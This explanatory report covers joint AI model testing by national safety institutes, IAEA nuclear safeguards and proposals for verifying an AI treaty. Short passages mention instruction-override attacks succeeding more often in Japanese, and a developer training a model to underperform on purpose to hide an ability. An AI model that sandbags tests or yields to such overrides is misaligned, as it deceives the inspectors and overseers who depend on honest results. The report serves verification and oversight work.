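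China was not a founding member of the network and has not joined since. The network has still tested models in Chinese, with Australia's team checking the answers in Mandarin and Canada's team checking those in Cantonese.

### One model, three scores

In the pilot, in October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes each tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* reports that the model scored 96.4% in the United States, 94.8% in Britain and 89.9% in Singapore on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The scores differed although all three teams showed the model eight solved examples and asked it to reason step by step, and the American and Singaporean teams used the same eight examples.

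The teams exchanged code and logs and read the transcripts together. They traced the differences to the limit on the length of the model's answers and to the parser, the software that extracts the final answer from the text. A limit that is too short cuts the model off before it reaches a result. A crude parser might look for "1250" and mark "$1,250.00" wrong. After the teams aligned these details, Singapore's score rose by 6.3 percentage points to 96.2%, although the model had not changed. The British and American error margins of about half a point would not have revealed such a fault, because they measure chance variation and not mistakes in the set-up.

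A reading test produced a wider gap, and debugging could not remove it. The British team gave the model basic instructions and no examples, and it scored 73.3 out of 100. The Singaporean team added four examples and got 77.5. The American team asked for step-by-step reasoning, spent extra time improving the instructions and got 82.7. Each score correctly measures a slightly different aspect of what the model can do, and the institutes found that reporting the whole range described the model better than any single figure.

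### What an automated grader missed

Members presented a second exercise in Paris in February 2025. Britain led a part on cybersecurity, and Singapore and Japan led a larger part on whether safeguards hold in different languages.

In the cybersecurity part, the network applied the main lesson of the pilot by agreeing on the wording of prompts in advance and using a single software framework, Britain's Inspect, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025). Britain then ran Mistral Large, a French open-weight model, 800 times on a set of hacking tasks in English and Korean, and 130,000 times on a French set of prompts. The common format made the results quicker to review.

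The shared framework also had a drawback that the network does not discuss. The institutes found Singapore's error because three teams had set up the same test separately. If every member uses the same framework, a fault in it will affect every score equally, and their agreement will look like confirmation that the scores are correct.

For the language tests, members translated more than 6,000 prompts about privacy, crime, intellectual property and attempts to override a model's instructions. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports the results for Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2 in ten languages, without identifying which scores belong to which model. Singapore ran all the tests. A third AI model graded the answers, and people from the institutes checked its grades. Australia and Japan repeated the Mandarin and Japanese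 tests on their own systems, but the paper does not compare their scores with Singapore's.

The Japanese results depended heavily on the grader. Each model answered 400 prompts, and both the automated grader and Japanese staff marked the answers as acceptable or unacceptable.

| | Unacceptable, by the grader | Unacceptable, by people | Acceptable, by the grader | Acceptable, by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
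| First model | 41 | 81 | 89.75% | 79.75% |
| Second model | 11 | 30 | 97.25% | 92.5% |

If a rule allowed a model to answer up to 15% of these prompts badly, the first model would pass with the automated grader and fail with human graders. Doubling the automated grader's count would not correct for the difference in both models, because the grader missed about half of the first model's bad answers but nearly two-thirds of the second's. The real gap may be wider, because the human graders could see the automated verdicts and may have deferred to some.

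Across the languages, the grader most often went wrong when a model opened with a warning but then gave harmful help. Its verdicts differed from those of human reviewers on 18.9% of answers in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and 6.7% in Korean. The human verdicts were not a fixed standard, since Korea's four reviewers often disagreed with each other and some changed their own verdicts on a second reading.

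Translation introduced errors. One English prompt asked a model to "forge" someone's handwriting, but the Malay version used a neutral word for copying, so the two versions tested different things. Another prompt asked for the word "Hello" in Spanish, but the translator changed "Hello" to "Helo", and the model refused because "Helo" is not an English word. Even an accurate translation may not test the same offence in another country. A Canadian reviewer pointed out that a prompt about copying T. S. Eliot's poems no longer tested copyright in Canada, where protection expired in 2016.

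Some differences between languages were real. For one model in Japan's tests, attacks that tried to override the model's instructions succeeded 63.7% of the time in Japanese and 26.3% in English. Testing only in English would have missed most of that weakness.

Members did not take part on equal terms. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) classifies Kenya's role as "extractive collaboration". Kenyan staff marked the Kiswahili answers and wrote that part of the report, but they did not choose the models or the measures, and the records show no right to repeat the test. The criticism is fair about Kenya's lack of control over the test but weaker about its ability to repeat it, because the models' weights and the prompts were public, and Kenya probably lacked computing power and staff more than permission. In the third exercise, Kenya wrote ten of the tasks.

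### Testing agents

The third exercise, published in July 2025, covered AI agents. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that every member except the United States took part. The participants used two automated graders instead of one, and kept the graders' verdicts off the sheets where people recorded their own.

Singapore led tests of fraud and data leaks, with 156 tasks in each of nine languages. On average, one agent passed 46% of them and the other 23%. Refusing a harmless task or failing to complete it also counted as a failure, so not every failure was harmful. In English, about 30% of the harmless tasks failed because the agent could not carry them out. One grader's verdicts differed from people's in 15% to 36% of cases, depending on the language, and the other's in 23% to 41%. Grading agents seems considerably harder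 than grading chatbots, although the two exercises used different models and tasks.

In the cybersecurity part, the British, European and Australian bodies ran two open models on two sets of hacking tasks, with ten attempts at each task. They first checked that their set-ups were consistent, and then each body changed different settings to see which ones affected the results.

- **Choice of tasks** mattered most. One model solved about two-thirds of the easier set but only about a tenth of the harder one.
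- **Temperature**, the setting that controls how random a model's output is, affected the two models differently. One model's average score on the easier set fell by about 39% as the temperature rose from 0.55 to 1.15, while the other's barely changed. If laboratories agreed to use 1.15, their results would match but would understate the first model.
- **Number of attempts** changed what a score meant. One model solved 45 of the 79 easier tasks on some attempts and not on others. It would get credit for all 45 if one success in ten were enough, but not if it had a single attempt.
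- **Text limits** mattered little. Doubling the amount of text a model could process, from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens (word fragments), scarcely raised its success rate.

Faults in the tests also lowered the scores. In one task, four of ten attempts failed because the instructions called a file "encrypt.txt" when its name was "encrypt.py". A keyword search found signs of broken tools, missing files or similar faults in 40% of one model's failures and 13% of the other's. Better models might have worked around some of these faults, so a comparison of two models partly measures how well each works around faults in the test.

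Smaller groups of institutes can continue this work without the whole network. Singapore AISI's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge 2026* mentions a joint evaluation by just the Singaporean and Korean institutes, which tested agents for data leaks.

### The July 2026 guidance

The network, now known by the initials NAAIMES, completed its first guidance document in time for a meeting in Seoul in July 2026. NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026) advises outside evaluators who run existing, automatically graded tests for governments and businesses. Much of the advice would have prevented the errors in the joint exercises. It recommends that evaluators define what they want to measure, begin with a small trial run, repeat each question and check a sample of the automated grades against human ones. They should also record the model's version, its settings, the company hosting it and whether its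 safeguards were on, and keep the full logs.

The most specific recommendation is to tune on one set of questions and report results on another. Evaluators often adjust their instructions until a model does its best, and if they do this on the questions they report, the score partly reflects their tuning effort. The guidance suggests using two to five questions for early experiments, 70% to 80% for tuning and the remaining 20% to 30% only for the final result. On a 200-question test, the reported score might then rest on 40 questions. At a true success rate of 50%, chance alone would give that score a margin of error of about 15 percentage points either way, so a small test can be free of tuning bias and still be too imprecise to rank two similar models.

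The guidance is sound but narrow, which may be why ten members were able to agree on it. It leaves out agents, attacks on safeguards, uplift studies and the design of new tests. It also doesn't cover how to interpret results, so two governments could follow every step, get the same score and still disagree about whether the model is dangerous.

Members took several unresolved questions to Seoul. They had listed five in February, in UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*: whether to tie each test to a theory of how harm would occur, what to test first when money is short, which information to share, how flexible report templates should be, and how to test a whole system instead of the model alone. Individual institutes have since published their own views on three of these, which are not yet common rules. For example, Singapore AISI's *How should evaluators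 test AI systems as opposed to models* argues that tests should reflect a system's purpose and how real users interact with it. UK AISI says the network will next seek agreement on further practices, particularly for agents.

### What institutes can share

Methods are easier to share than results. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) proposes sorting information that would be useful to the network into three groups, based on whether it belongs to a company and whether a leak would help someone build more capable AI or misuse it.

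| Information | Use to partners | Danger of sharing it | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing standards and software, definitions of incidents, lessons on running an institute | Common methods and less duplicated work | Low | Share by default |
| Results after a model's release, detailed test methods, forecasts of risk | Agreement on what current models can do | Leaks could reveal ways to draw out dangerous abilities, and companies may object | Decide case by case |
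| Results before release, access to unreleased models, trained parameters, reports of security incidents at AI companies | Early warning | Rivals or criminals could gain trade secrets or learn of weaknesses | Keep from the network, but perhaps share with a close ally |

Sharing a test result can be dangerous even if the method is kept secret. If an institute reports that a model is unexpectedly good at one step in making a pathogen, it tells an attacker which step to ask about. A company might also refuse the next test if its unreleased results reached a competitor through a foreign government. Thurnherr expects the balance to shift if institutes gain legal powers to demand information, because they would then have less reason to fear losing a company's goodwill.

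The scheme is sensible for institutes that rely on consent, but it would leave most of the network without the information it needs in an emergency. Canada or Kenya would receive good testing software but no warning that an unreleased model could hack into hospitals. Most members would also see few incident reports from abroad, the problem the UN scientific panel had warned about. Even close allies are not guaranteed to share information with each other, as Britain learned in September 2026.

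### From partners to rivals

The joint exercises are good evidence that an intergovernmental body could agree on methods and reproduce results. In the pilot, three institutes reduced the gap between their mathematics scores from 6.5 to 1.6 percentage points in about two months. Members also changed their procedures after each exercise. However, the evidence on reproducibility depends heavily on the pilot because it gives the clearest comparison of separate laboratories running the same test.

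This work could help with treaty verification even if no rival joins the network. An inspector cannot recognise a deception smaller than the usual difference between honest laboratories' results. If honest teams' reading scores for the same model can differ by nine points, a state that secretly lowered its model's score by eight could blame the wording of the prompts. That excuse would fail if agreed methods reduced the difference to two points, at least for a model the state had submitted.

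The exercises provide almost no evidence on whether rivals would cooperate. Sharing logs of a public model's mathematics answers exposed no secrets, and the three governments in the pilot had little reason to suspect one another of cheating. Rivals might treat a six-point gap as fraud, or refuse to share logs that reveal how their experts test weapons-related abilities. Because China has not taken part, the network has not faced either problem. A joint test with a Chinese institute on an open-weight model would be a modest first step, since both sides could download the same file and neither would have to let the other into a data centre.

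Some of the network's methods would also need to change to work against a dishonest party. NAAIMES advises evaluators to check that early results roughly match the developer's published scores and to investigate large differences. With an honest developer, this check helps catch a faulty set-up, such as the one that at first made GLM-5.3 look almost harmless in Japan's tests. But a developer that wanted to hide an ability could train the model to underperform and publish a low score, which the inspector's equally low result would seem to confirm.

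## Nuclear safeguards as a working system of treaty verification

The IAEA, the nuclear inspectorate in Vienna, has to allow for dishonest states, whereas members of the AI testing network could assume that their partners were honest. Nearly every country has joined the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), under which all but five of them promise not to build nuclear weapons, and the agency checks whether they keep that promise. Its inspections and accounting of nuclear material, called safeguards, have run for more than half a century and are better evidence about treaty verification than anything an AI institute has done.

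In 2025 the IAEA carried out nearly 3,000 field verifications across 191 states, maintained nearly 1,400 cameras and checked more than 24,000 seals, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). Despite this scale, the agency acknowledges in its safeguards glossary that absolute assurance is impossible. It says it seeks to give "credible assurances" and to deter cheating through the risk of early detection.

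### From declaration to Security Council

In a state without nuclear weapons, safeguards usually work like this:

1. **Legal agreement.** The state signs a comprehensive safeguards agreement, which covers all its nuclear material in peaceful use, including any it fails to mention.
2. **Declaration.** The state reports what material it has and how its facilities are built. Inspectors compare the buildings with the drawings.
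3. **Material accounting.** Each facility keeps a balance, much as a warehouse does. Opening stock plus receipts, minus shipments, should equal the stock at the end.
4. **Seals and cameras.** Between visits, a broken seal shows that someone has opened a container, and cameras record movements. If both are intact, inspectors do not have to measure everything again.
5. **Inspection.** Inspectors compare the facility's records with its reports, count items and measure some of them. They make some visits without notice.
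6. **Sampling.** Laboratories analyse small amounts of the material, and dust that inspectors wipe from surfaces.
7. **Evaluation.** Staff in Vienna combine these results with satellite images and other information, some of it from national intelligence services, and draw a conclusion about each state every year.
8. **Report.** The director general reports to the Board of Governors, on which 35 states sit. If the Board finds that a state has broken its agreement, it reports the state to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions.

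The steps overlap because a cheating state could evade any one of them in several ways. The IAEA lists falsifying records, replacing fuel with dummies, tampering with cameras, and borrowing material from another facility for an inspection. Checking accounts alone would not reveal borrowed material, but a seal on the other facility's store might.

Inspectors also have to guard against the charge that they brought the evidence in themselves. Analysis of dust samples can detect single particles a few thousandths of a millimetre across, so a speck from an inspector's sleeve could incriminate an innocent state. Sampling teams have at least two people, and usually only one of them touches the cloth used to collect the dust. Before going in, the team can sample their own hands and clothing, to check later whether they carried the particles with them.

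### Significant quantities and detection times

The agency has to decide how much missing material matters and how quickly it needs to notice. It calls the amount from which a state might be able to make one bomb, after allowing for losses in manufacture, a significant quantity. The time available depends on how much work the material still needs. The IAEA uses these figures:

| Material | Significant quantity | Time to turn it into bomb components |
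|---|---|---|
| Plutonium metal | 8 kg | 7 to 10 days |
| Highly enriched uranium metal (at least 20% uranium-235) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7 to 10 days |
| Pure compounds of either | As above | 1 to 3 weeks |
| Either one in used reactor fuel | As above | 1 to 3 months |
| Uranium below 20% uranium-235 | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3 to 12 months |

Under the International Atomic Energy Agency's standard criteria, inspectors check unused plutonium and highly enriched uranium about once a month, used fuel every three months and less sensitive material once a year. These intervals are based on estimates of how long a state would need to turn each material into weapon components, assuming it has already built its workshops and practised on substitutes.

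Critics think the quantities are far too large. *Adequacy of IAEA's safeguards for achieving timely detection* repeats a proposal by the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, to cut the figures for plutonium and highly enriched uranium about eightfold, which would lower the plutonium figure to 1 kg. It also points out that one significant quantity of 20% enriched uranium can be further enriched into about three significant quantities of weapons-grade uranium. The agency's longer detection time for 20% enriched uranium partly answers this second criticism, since further enrichment takes time, but it does not address the argument for cutting the figures.

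### How many containers to check

Inspectors can rarely measure everything in a large store, so they measure a random sample. Let N be the number of containers and d the smallest number a thief would have to empty to obtain a significant quantity. If inspectors measure n containers, each empty one escapes with a chance of about 1 − n/N, and all of them escape with a chance of about (1 − n/N)^d. Setting that equal to β, the accepted chance of missing them all, and solving for n gives the agency's formula:

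n = N(1 − β^(1/d)), rounded up

In a store of 1,000 containers that each hold 0.8 kg of plutonium, a thief would have to empty ten to steal 8 kg. If the agency accepts a 5% chance of missing all ten, inspectors must check 1,000 × (1 − 0.05^(1/10)), or 259 containers. If each container held 8 kg, the thief would need only one, and inspectors would have to check 950. Sampling therefore detects the theft of a given amount much more easily when each container holds less.

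The IAEA commonly plans for a lower chance of detection than 95%:

| Planned chance of detection | Containers to check if 10 are empty | Containers to check if 1 is empty |
|---|---|---|
| 20% (low) | 23 | 200 |
| 50% (medium) | 67 | 500 |
| 90% (high) | 206 | 900 |
| 95% | 259 | 950 |

Even a medium probability of detection can deter a state that has to keep its secret for a long time. If the empty containers stayed in the store through three independent inspections, each with a 50% chance of detecting the theft, the thief would have a 12.5% chance of escaping all three.

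Adopting the critics' smaller quantity would make inspections much more expensive. If 1 kg of plutonium counted as significant, a thief would need to take only two of the 0.8 kg containers, and inspectors would have to check 777 containers instead of 259 for a 95% chance of detecting the theft. Cost may be one reason the official figure has lasted.

The formula also assumes that inspectors recognise a falsified container when they measure it. If their instrument detected only half of the falsified containers in the sample, the chance of missing all ten would rise from 5% to about 25%. A thief could make falsified containers harder to detect by taking a little from many instead of emptying a few. The agency therefore divides its sample between quick tests, which detect empty containers, and slower ones that can detect a small shortfall.

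Plants that process plutonium as a liquid or powder are harder to check, because their accounts never balance exactly. As an invented example, suppose the uncertainty in a plant's annual balance, measured as one standard deviation, is 8 kg. If the agency accepts false alarms 1% of the time, it raises an alarm only when the apparent loss exceeds about 18.6 kg. A theft of 8 kg would trigger that alarm only about 9% of the time, so inspectors at these plants have to rely much more on cameras, seals and frequent visits.

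The agency does not always reach its own targets. FDD (2017), a Washington think tank, reproduced results for the year 2000 from 276 facilities with material that could be used in a bomb without further enrichment. Inspectors fully met the quantity goal at 88% of these facilities and the timing goals at 85%. These figures measure whether inspectors completed the planned work at declared sites, so a secret plant would not have changed them.

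### Iraq and the undeclared buildings

Iraq exploited that gap. In the 1980s inspectors visited its nuclear centre at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, about twice a year and counted its reactor fuel. All of the fuel was still there in November 1990. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council gave the agency the right to inspect anywhere in Iraq, and within months inspectors had uncovered a large secret programme to enrich uranium. Some of the work had gone on at Tuwaitha itself, in buildings the inspectors had never entered. When a team found lorries carrying away enrichment equipment in June 1991, Iraqi guards fired warning shots.

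Iraq's declaration was correct, apart from a few grams of plutonium it had made secretly, in that the listed material was where Iraq said it was, but it was badly incomplete. Checking every container on the list instead of a sample would not have helped, because N in the formula counts only what the state has declared.

Iraq's agreement already covered undeclared material, so the agency mainly lacked practical ways to look for it. In 1993 it began Programme 93+2, a review of how to check that states' declarations are complete as well as correct. The agency could already take some of the proposed measures under its existing powers. The rest needed new consent from states and became the Model Additional Protocol of 1997.

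A state that adopts the Additional Protocol must report much more, including its uranium mines, research that uses no nuclear material, and factories that make enrichment equipment. Inspectors can visit more places, usually with 24 hours' notice, and take dust samples there. They still cannot search wherever they like. For example, sampling over a wide area first requires the Board's approval and consultations with the state.

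The Additional Protocol is voluntary. In 2024, 182 states had comprehensive agreements and 137 of them also had the protocol, according to the IAEA. For 75 states, the agency concluded that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use. For another 61 with the protocol, it could confirm this only for the material they had declared. More than 25 years after the reform, the agency can give its full assurance for about two in five of the states with comprehensive agreements. It has nonetheless kept nuclear material accounting and its verification in the field, which IAEA (2014) describes as the core of the system.

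### North Korea and the false declaration

In May 1992 North Korea declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium in a single operation in 1990. Inspectors sampled the plutonium, the waste, and dust in the plant. Laboratories used the americium in the samples to estimate when the separation had taken place, because separation removes americium and one form of plutonium then decays into more of it at a known rate. The results suggested several operations between 1989 and 1991, and the waste did not match the plutonium. North Korea might have been hiding anything from a few grams to several kilograms.

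American satellite photographs showed two sites that appeared to hold undeclared nuclear waste, and in February 1993 the agency demanded access to them. North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the NPT. In April the Board reported North Korea to the Security Council, which urged it to reconsider but imposed no penalty. A 1994 deal with the United States froze North Korea's nuclear plants but collapsed in 2002. North Korea then expelled the inspectors, and in 2006 it tested a nuclear bomb.

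Verification succeeded here, since the agency caught a false declaration within months of its first inspection and had evidence good enough to convince most of the Board. But it could not compel North Korea to open the two sites, and the governments that could have applied pressure disagreed about how much to use. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, a 2025 proposal by Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues for limiting AI training, warns that enforcement without verification invites secret evasion. North Korea shows the opposite problem, in which verification works but enforcement is too weak. The IAEA's *Safeguards in 2025* still lists being ready to return "if and when requested" among the agency's priorities.

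### Iran and the loss of access

Iran's case began as a dispute about whether its nuclear declarations were complete. In *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (31 May 2025), the IAEA's director general found that Iran had not credibly explained undeclared nuclear material and activities at three places that had been part of a secret programme until the early 2000s. Foreign intelligence had helped identify one of them, a warehouse at Turquzabad. Israel's prime minister named it publicly in 2018, and inspectors later found uranium particles there.

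On 12 June 2025 the Board found Iran in breach of its agreement by 19 votes to 3, with Russia and China voting against. Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan the same day. Inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June, but that morning Israel began a 12-day bombing campaign, which the United States later joined.

The IAEA has not been able to verify Iran's most sensitive uranium since the bombing began. It estimates that Iran had 440.9 kg enriched to up to 60% that day, but it cannot establish the stockpile's present size, composition or location, according to EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026). At 60%, that amount contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, or between ten and eleven significant quantities. Inspectors should check such material every month, but by mid-November 2026 they had missed 17 months of checks.

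Diplomacy restored some access for a time. In September 2025 Iran and the IAEA agreed in Cairo on procedures for inspections, and Iran then admitted inspectors to almost all the facilities that the attacks had not affected, according to the director general's statement to the Board (IAEA, 2025). Iran still sent no report on the bombed sites. By late November, earlier Security Council resolutions on Iran were back in effect, according to the *U.S. Statement* (2025). The resolutions did not bring inspectors back to the bombed sites, and in February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran again.

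An interim peace accord in June 2026 briefly raised hopes for inspections. Rafael Grossi, the agency's director general, read the accord as requiring them, but Iran's deputy foreign minister said there were no plans to allow them (Kelly, 2026, *Iran deal grants access to nuclear inspectors, IAEA chief says*). Grossi wanted inspectors to begin by checking whether their old seals were intact and whether any material was missing. By November they had still not been able to do this. Their only inspections in the latest quarter were at the undamaged Bushehr power station (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*). The agency does not know the exact location of the new Isfahan plant or whether it contains nuclear material (Reuters, 2026, *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says*).

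Iran and Western governments blame each other for the disruption to inspections. The United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" and said no technical obstacle kept inspectors out. Iran's ambassador replied that holding Iran responsible reversed cause and effect, according to *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026) by the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV. Iran also told the agency that talks on monitoring could not proceed under American threats of attack, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). It complained about an American reward of up to $20 million for information on its programme, and stressed that the agency must keep what it learns confidential.

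The attacks explain why inspections stopped. They are a weaker excuse for Iran's failure to account for the uranium for 17 months, because it could have done so on paper. Iran might answer that revealing the location would also help anyone planning another strike, but it is still legally required to report. Other governments, however, have seen Iran declare a plant one day and come under attack the next. Although the declaration almost certainly did not cause the attack, a government with powerful enemies may still conclude that it is safer to declare less.

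Iran also shows how enforcement can damage verification. Before June 2025, inspectors could at least measure the country's declared stockpile of enriched uranium. The bombing that month wrecked the known enrichment plants, but it left governments knowing less about the uranium.

### Which parts an AI institute has practised

Laboratory analysis exposed North Korea's false declaration, but it depended on work done by others. An agreement had given inspectors access to the plant, and North Korea's declaration was specific enough to be checked. American satellite images then revealed two suspect sites, and there was already a Board to receive the finding.

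National AI institutes have mainly practised the laboratory part of verification. The British institute has looked for models that underperform on purpose, which resembles looking for falsified containers, although developers supplied the models willingly. Its staff have also worked with access that a developer or a government could withdraw, so they have some experience, on a much smaller scale, of the problem inspectors faced in Iran.

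No institute has yet had a treaty right to enter a foreign data centre. None has yet reconciled a state's accounts of its chips, sealed equipment between visits, searched for a site that a government had hidden, or had to defend a finding before a board on which the accused state's allies had votes. The American center comes closest to legal access because its government can put heavy pressure on developers, but that government would itself be inspected under a treaty.

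Even the IAEA has little experience of inspecting the states that matter most for AI. The United States and China are two of the five nuclear-weapon states under the NPT, and those five accept safeguards only under voluntary agreements. The IAEA checks selected facilities from lists the states provide, and the states can withdraw material under the agreements' terms, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* and the IAEA's glossary. The IAEA's record is therefore strong evidence that inspectors can check declared material in states that have given up nuclear weapons, but much weaker evidence that the United States or China would let inspectors look for what it had not declared.

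## Proposals for verifying an agreement on AI development

No agreement on AI development exists, but researchers have written detailed proposals for verifying one. Most of these proposals assume that the United States and China would cooperate. Nuclear inspectors look for materials that are rare and hard to make, whereas inspectors under an AI agreement would have to monitor data centers, where the same chips can be used to train a dangerous model one week and answer customers' questions the next.

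### What inspectors would check

Scher and Thiergart work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants governments to halt the development of superhuman AI. They divide verification into three goals: locating the computing hardware, showing that known hardware is not running a large training job, and showing that model tests are authentic.

To locate the hardware, inspectors could visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to confirm that none leave. These inspections could begin immediately if the state allowed them. A government that did not want visitors might prefer chips that report their own position. These chips exchange signals with servers in known places, and the response times limit how far away the chips can be. This reveals only a rough location, but it requires chips that are better protected against tampering than current ones.

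Scher and Thiergart propose tracking chips from the factory instead of relying on searches for secret data centres. Few companies make advanced chips, so the count can start at a small number of places. Developers are also getting better at spreading one training job over many sites, so inspecting any single site reveals less.

Showing that known chips are not running a large training job is harder. An operator would keep a register of its chips' jobs, and verifiers would rerun some of them in a data centre that both sides trust. If the confirmed entries account for nearly all the chips' time, too little is left for a forbidden run. Another method is to limit the connections between groups of chips. Chips that train a model together must constantly exchange large amounts of data, while chips that answer users' questions send out little more than text. A slow connection outside each group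 therefore lets the chips serve users but makes large-scale training inefficient. Scher and Thiergart think limiting connections would need only minor changes to existing technology and no access to the operator's code.

Only the third goal, authentic test results, builds directly on the model testing that national institutes already do, alone and jointly. The new problem is proving which model they tested, because a state breaking a treaty could submit a harmless substitute.

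The main technical proposal is to test models in a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a chip that runs only code both sides have approved and keeps the data inside private. If the model's code and trained parameters are the same in the test as in everyday use, the result applies to the model in use, although it may not predict how that model behaves outside the test, a problem known as the evaluation gap. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, already sells chips with a version of this feature, but Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips could withstand attacks by a well-resourced state.

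### Six layers of evidence

Baker and colleagues describe six layers of evidence that could support their four claims for verification, mentioned earlier. They drew on published research and 18 expert interviews, and considered only work that uses thousands of AI chips for several months. Each layer could verify compliance by itself if it were complete, but none is complete today.

The first layer is security features inside the chips. A chip would log traces of its own activity, and verifiers would compare them confidentially with the operator's declaration. This could reveal undeclared work and declared models whose training did not match the description. This layer offers the closest view of what a chip did and perhaps the smallest margin of error. Companies already use some of these features for ordinary cybersecurity, but using them for verification poses unsolved technical problems.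 Both sides would also have to trust the supplier, which would be hard for China if the supplier is American. Owners might also have to replace chips that are not secure enough.

Network taps, the second layer, are separate devices that intercept the data passing between chips. Analysts then check that traffic against the work the operator declared. Engineers could attach some versions to existing chips, and each side could examine the device before accepting it. The strongest versions would need redesigned hardware around the chips. In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart estimated that one related design, a secure processor that monitors an AI chip from outside, could be ready for existing chips in under two years. Two years later, researchers still list such devices among proposed solutions.

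The third layer uses analog sensors, such as power meters, to estimate how much work a data centre did. If the declared jobs account for only part of that work, the operator would have to explain the rest. Verifiers would also repeat parts of the declared jobs to check that they are real. Like taps, sensors could be added to existing data centres. But researchers must first learn to accurately predict how much power a given job uses, and someone would have to build separate trusted computers for the analysis.

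Whistleblower programmes are the fourth layer. They protect and encourage employees who report violations, and could expose any kind of breach, including a hidden data centre. Governments could set them up now. How well they work depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal those people are.

The fifth layer is interviews, in which inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies. Interviews are also simple and have precedents, but a well-prepared employee may lie successfully. Baker and colleagues say better lie detection might help, but warn that governments could abuse it.

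National intelligence is the sixth layer. Agencies can use informants, intercepted communications and hacking without the other state's permission, and they can look for every type of violation. It is the only layer a state can use before an agreement exists. It is also the most adversarial, and an agency may be unable to convince anyone else of its findings without revealing its sources.

The layers that are ready are therefore the ones whose reliability is hardest to estimate. Using them together helps, though less than it may seem, because they can fail for the same reason. Suppose whistleblowing, interviews and intelligence each have a 30% chance of revealing a violation. If they are independent, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. But a small, loyal team that produces no whistleblowers may also conceal the violation in interviews. If whistleblowing and interviews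 always succeed or fail together, the combined chance falls to 51%.

*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), published by the Safe AI Forum on 24 November, uses a simpler classification, with three complementary approaches: oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification. Whistleblowing and interviews fit most naturally under oversight, repeated jobs and sealed tests under proof, and taps, sensors and chip features under infrastructure. Intelligence has no obvious place, perhaps because two governments can hardly design it together. The paper cautions that the mechanisms vary in maturity and that acceptable arrangements will need more research and testing. Its Chinese and Western authors agree on a common vocabulary, which is useful but commits neither government to anything.

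### A training run in numbers

Shih and colleagues also ask how governments can turn a broad goal, such as "develop AI responsibly", into a claim that someone can check, such as compliance with a limit on training compute.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), also from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. The agreement would ban training runs above 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP). Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

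Consider a data centre with 10,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second, which is roughly the speed of an H100. In practice, chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so suppose they achieve 40% of that speed for 30 days, or 2,592,000 seconds:

10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 2,592,000 ≈ 1.04 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The run is about ten times the draft's ban threshold and a thousand times the level at which monitoring begins. It would pass the monitoring level after 42 minutes and the ban threshold after just under three days. An inspector who visited once a month, as nuclear inspectors do for the most sensitive material, could arrive nearly four weeks after the run passed the ban threshold. The threshold is also low enough to prohibit anyone from training DeepSeek-R1 or OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B again. Scher and colleagues cite estimates that these open-weight models from 2025 took about 4 × 10²⁴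 and 5 × 10²⁴ operations to train, respectively.

To confirm the figure, a verifier would need to establish every number in the calculation:

| In the example | What the verifier must know | Effect of an error |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 chips | How many there are, and whether chips elsewhere worked on the same model | A second site of the same size doubles the total |
| 10¹⁵ operations a second | The type of chip and the precision of its arithmetic | Many chips run about twice as fast at lower precision |
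| 40% utilisation | How close the job came to the chips' top speed | 30% gives 7.8 × 10²⁴, and 50% gives 1.3 × 10²⁵ |
| 30 days | When the run started and stopped, and whether it continued an earlier one | Each extra day adds about 3.5 × 10²³ |
| One training job | Whether the chips were training a model or serving users | Time spent serving users does not count towards the limit |

These errors would not change the verdict here, because the run is so far over the limit, but they would for a run near it. A run on 1,000 chips for the same 30 days would break the ban at 40% utilisation (1.04 × 10²⁴) but not at 35% (9.1 × 10²³).

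Proving that no forbidden run took place is harder. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a University of Oxford report, lists the unequal burden of proving negative claims among the main difficulties of AI verification. For example, the 10,000 chips in the same data centre provide 7.2 million chip-hours in 30 days, and a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would use about 694,000 of them, or 9.6%. To rule out such a run, the operator must account for more than 90% of the month's chip-hours. Over a full year, the run would use only 0.8% of the chip-hours, so the operator must account for more than 99%.

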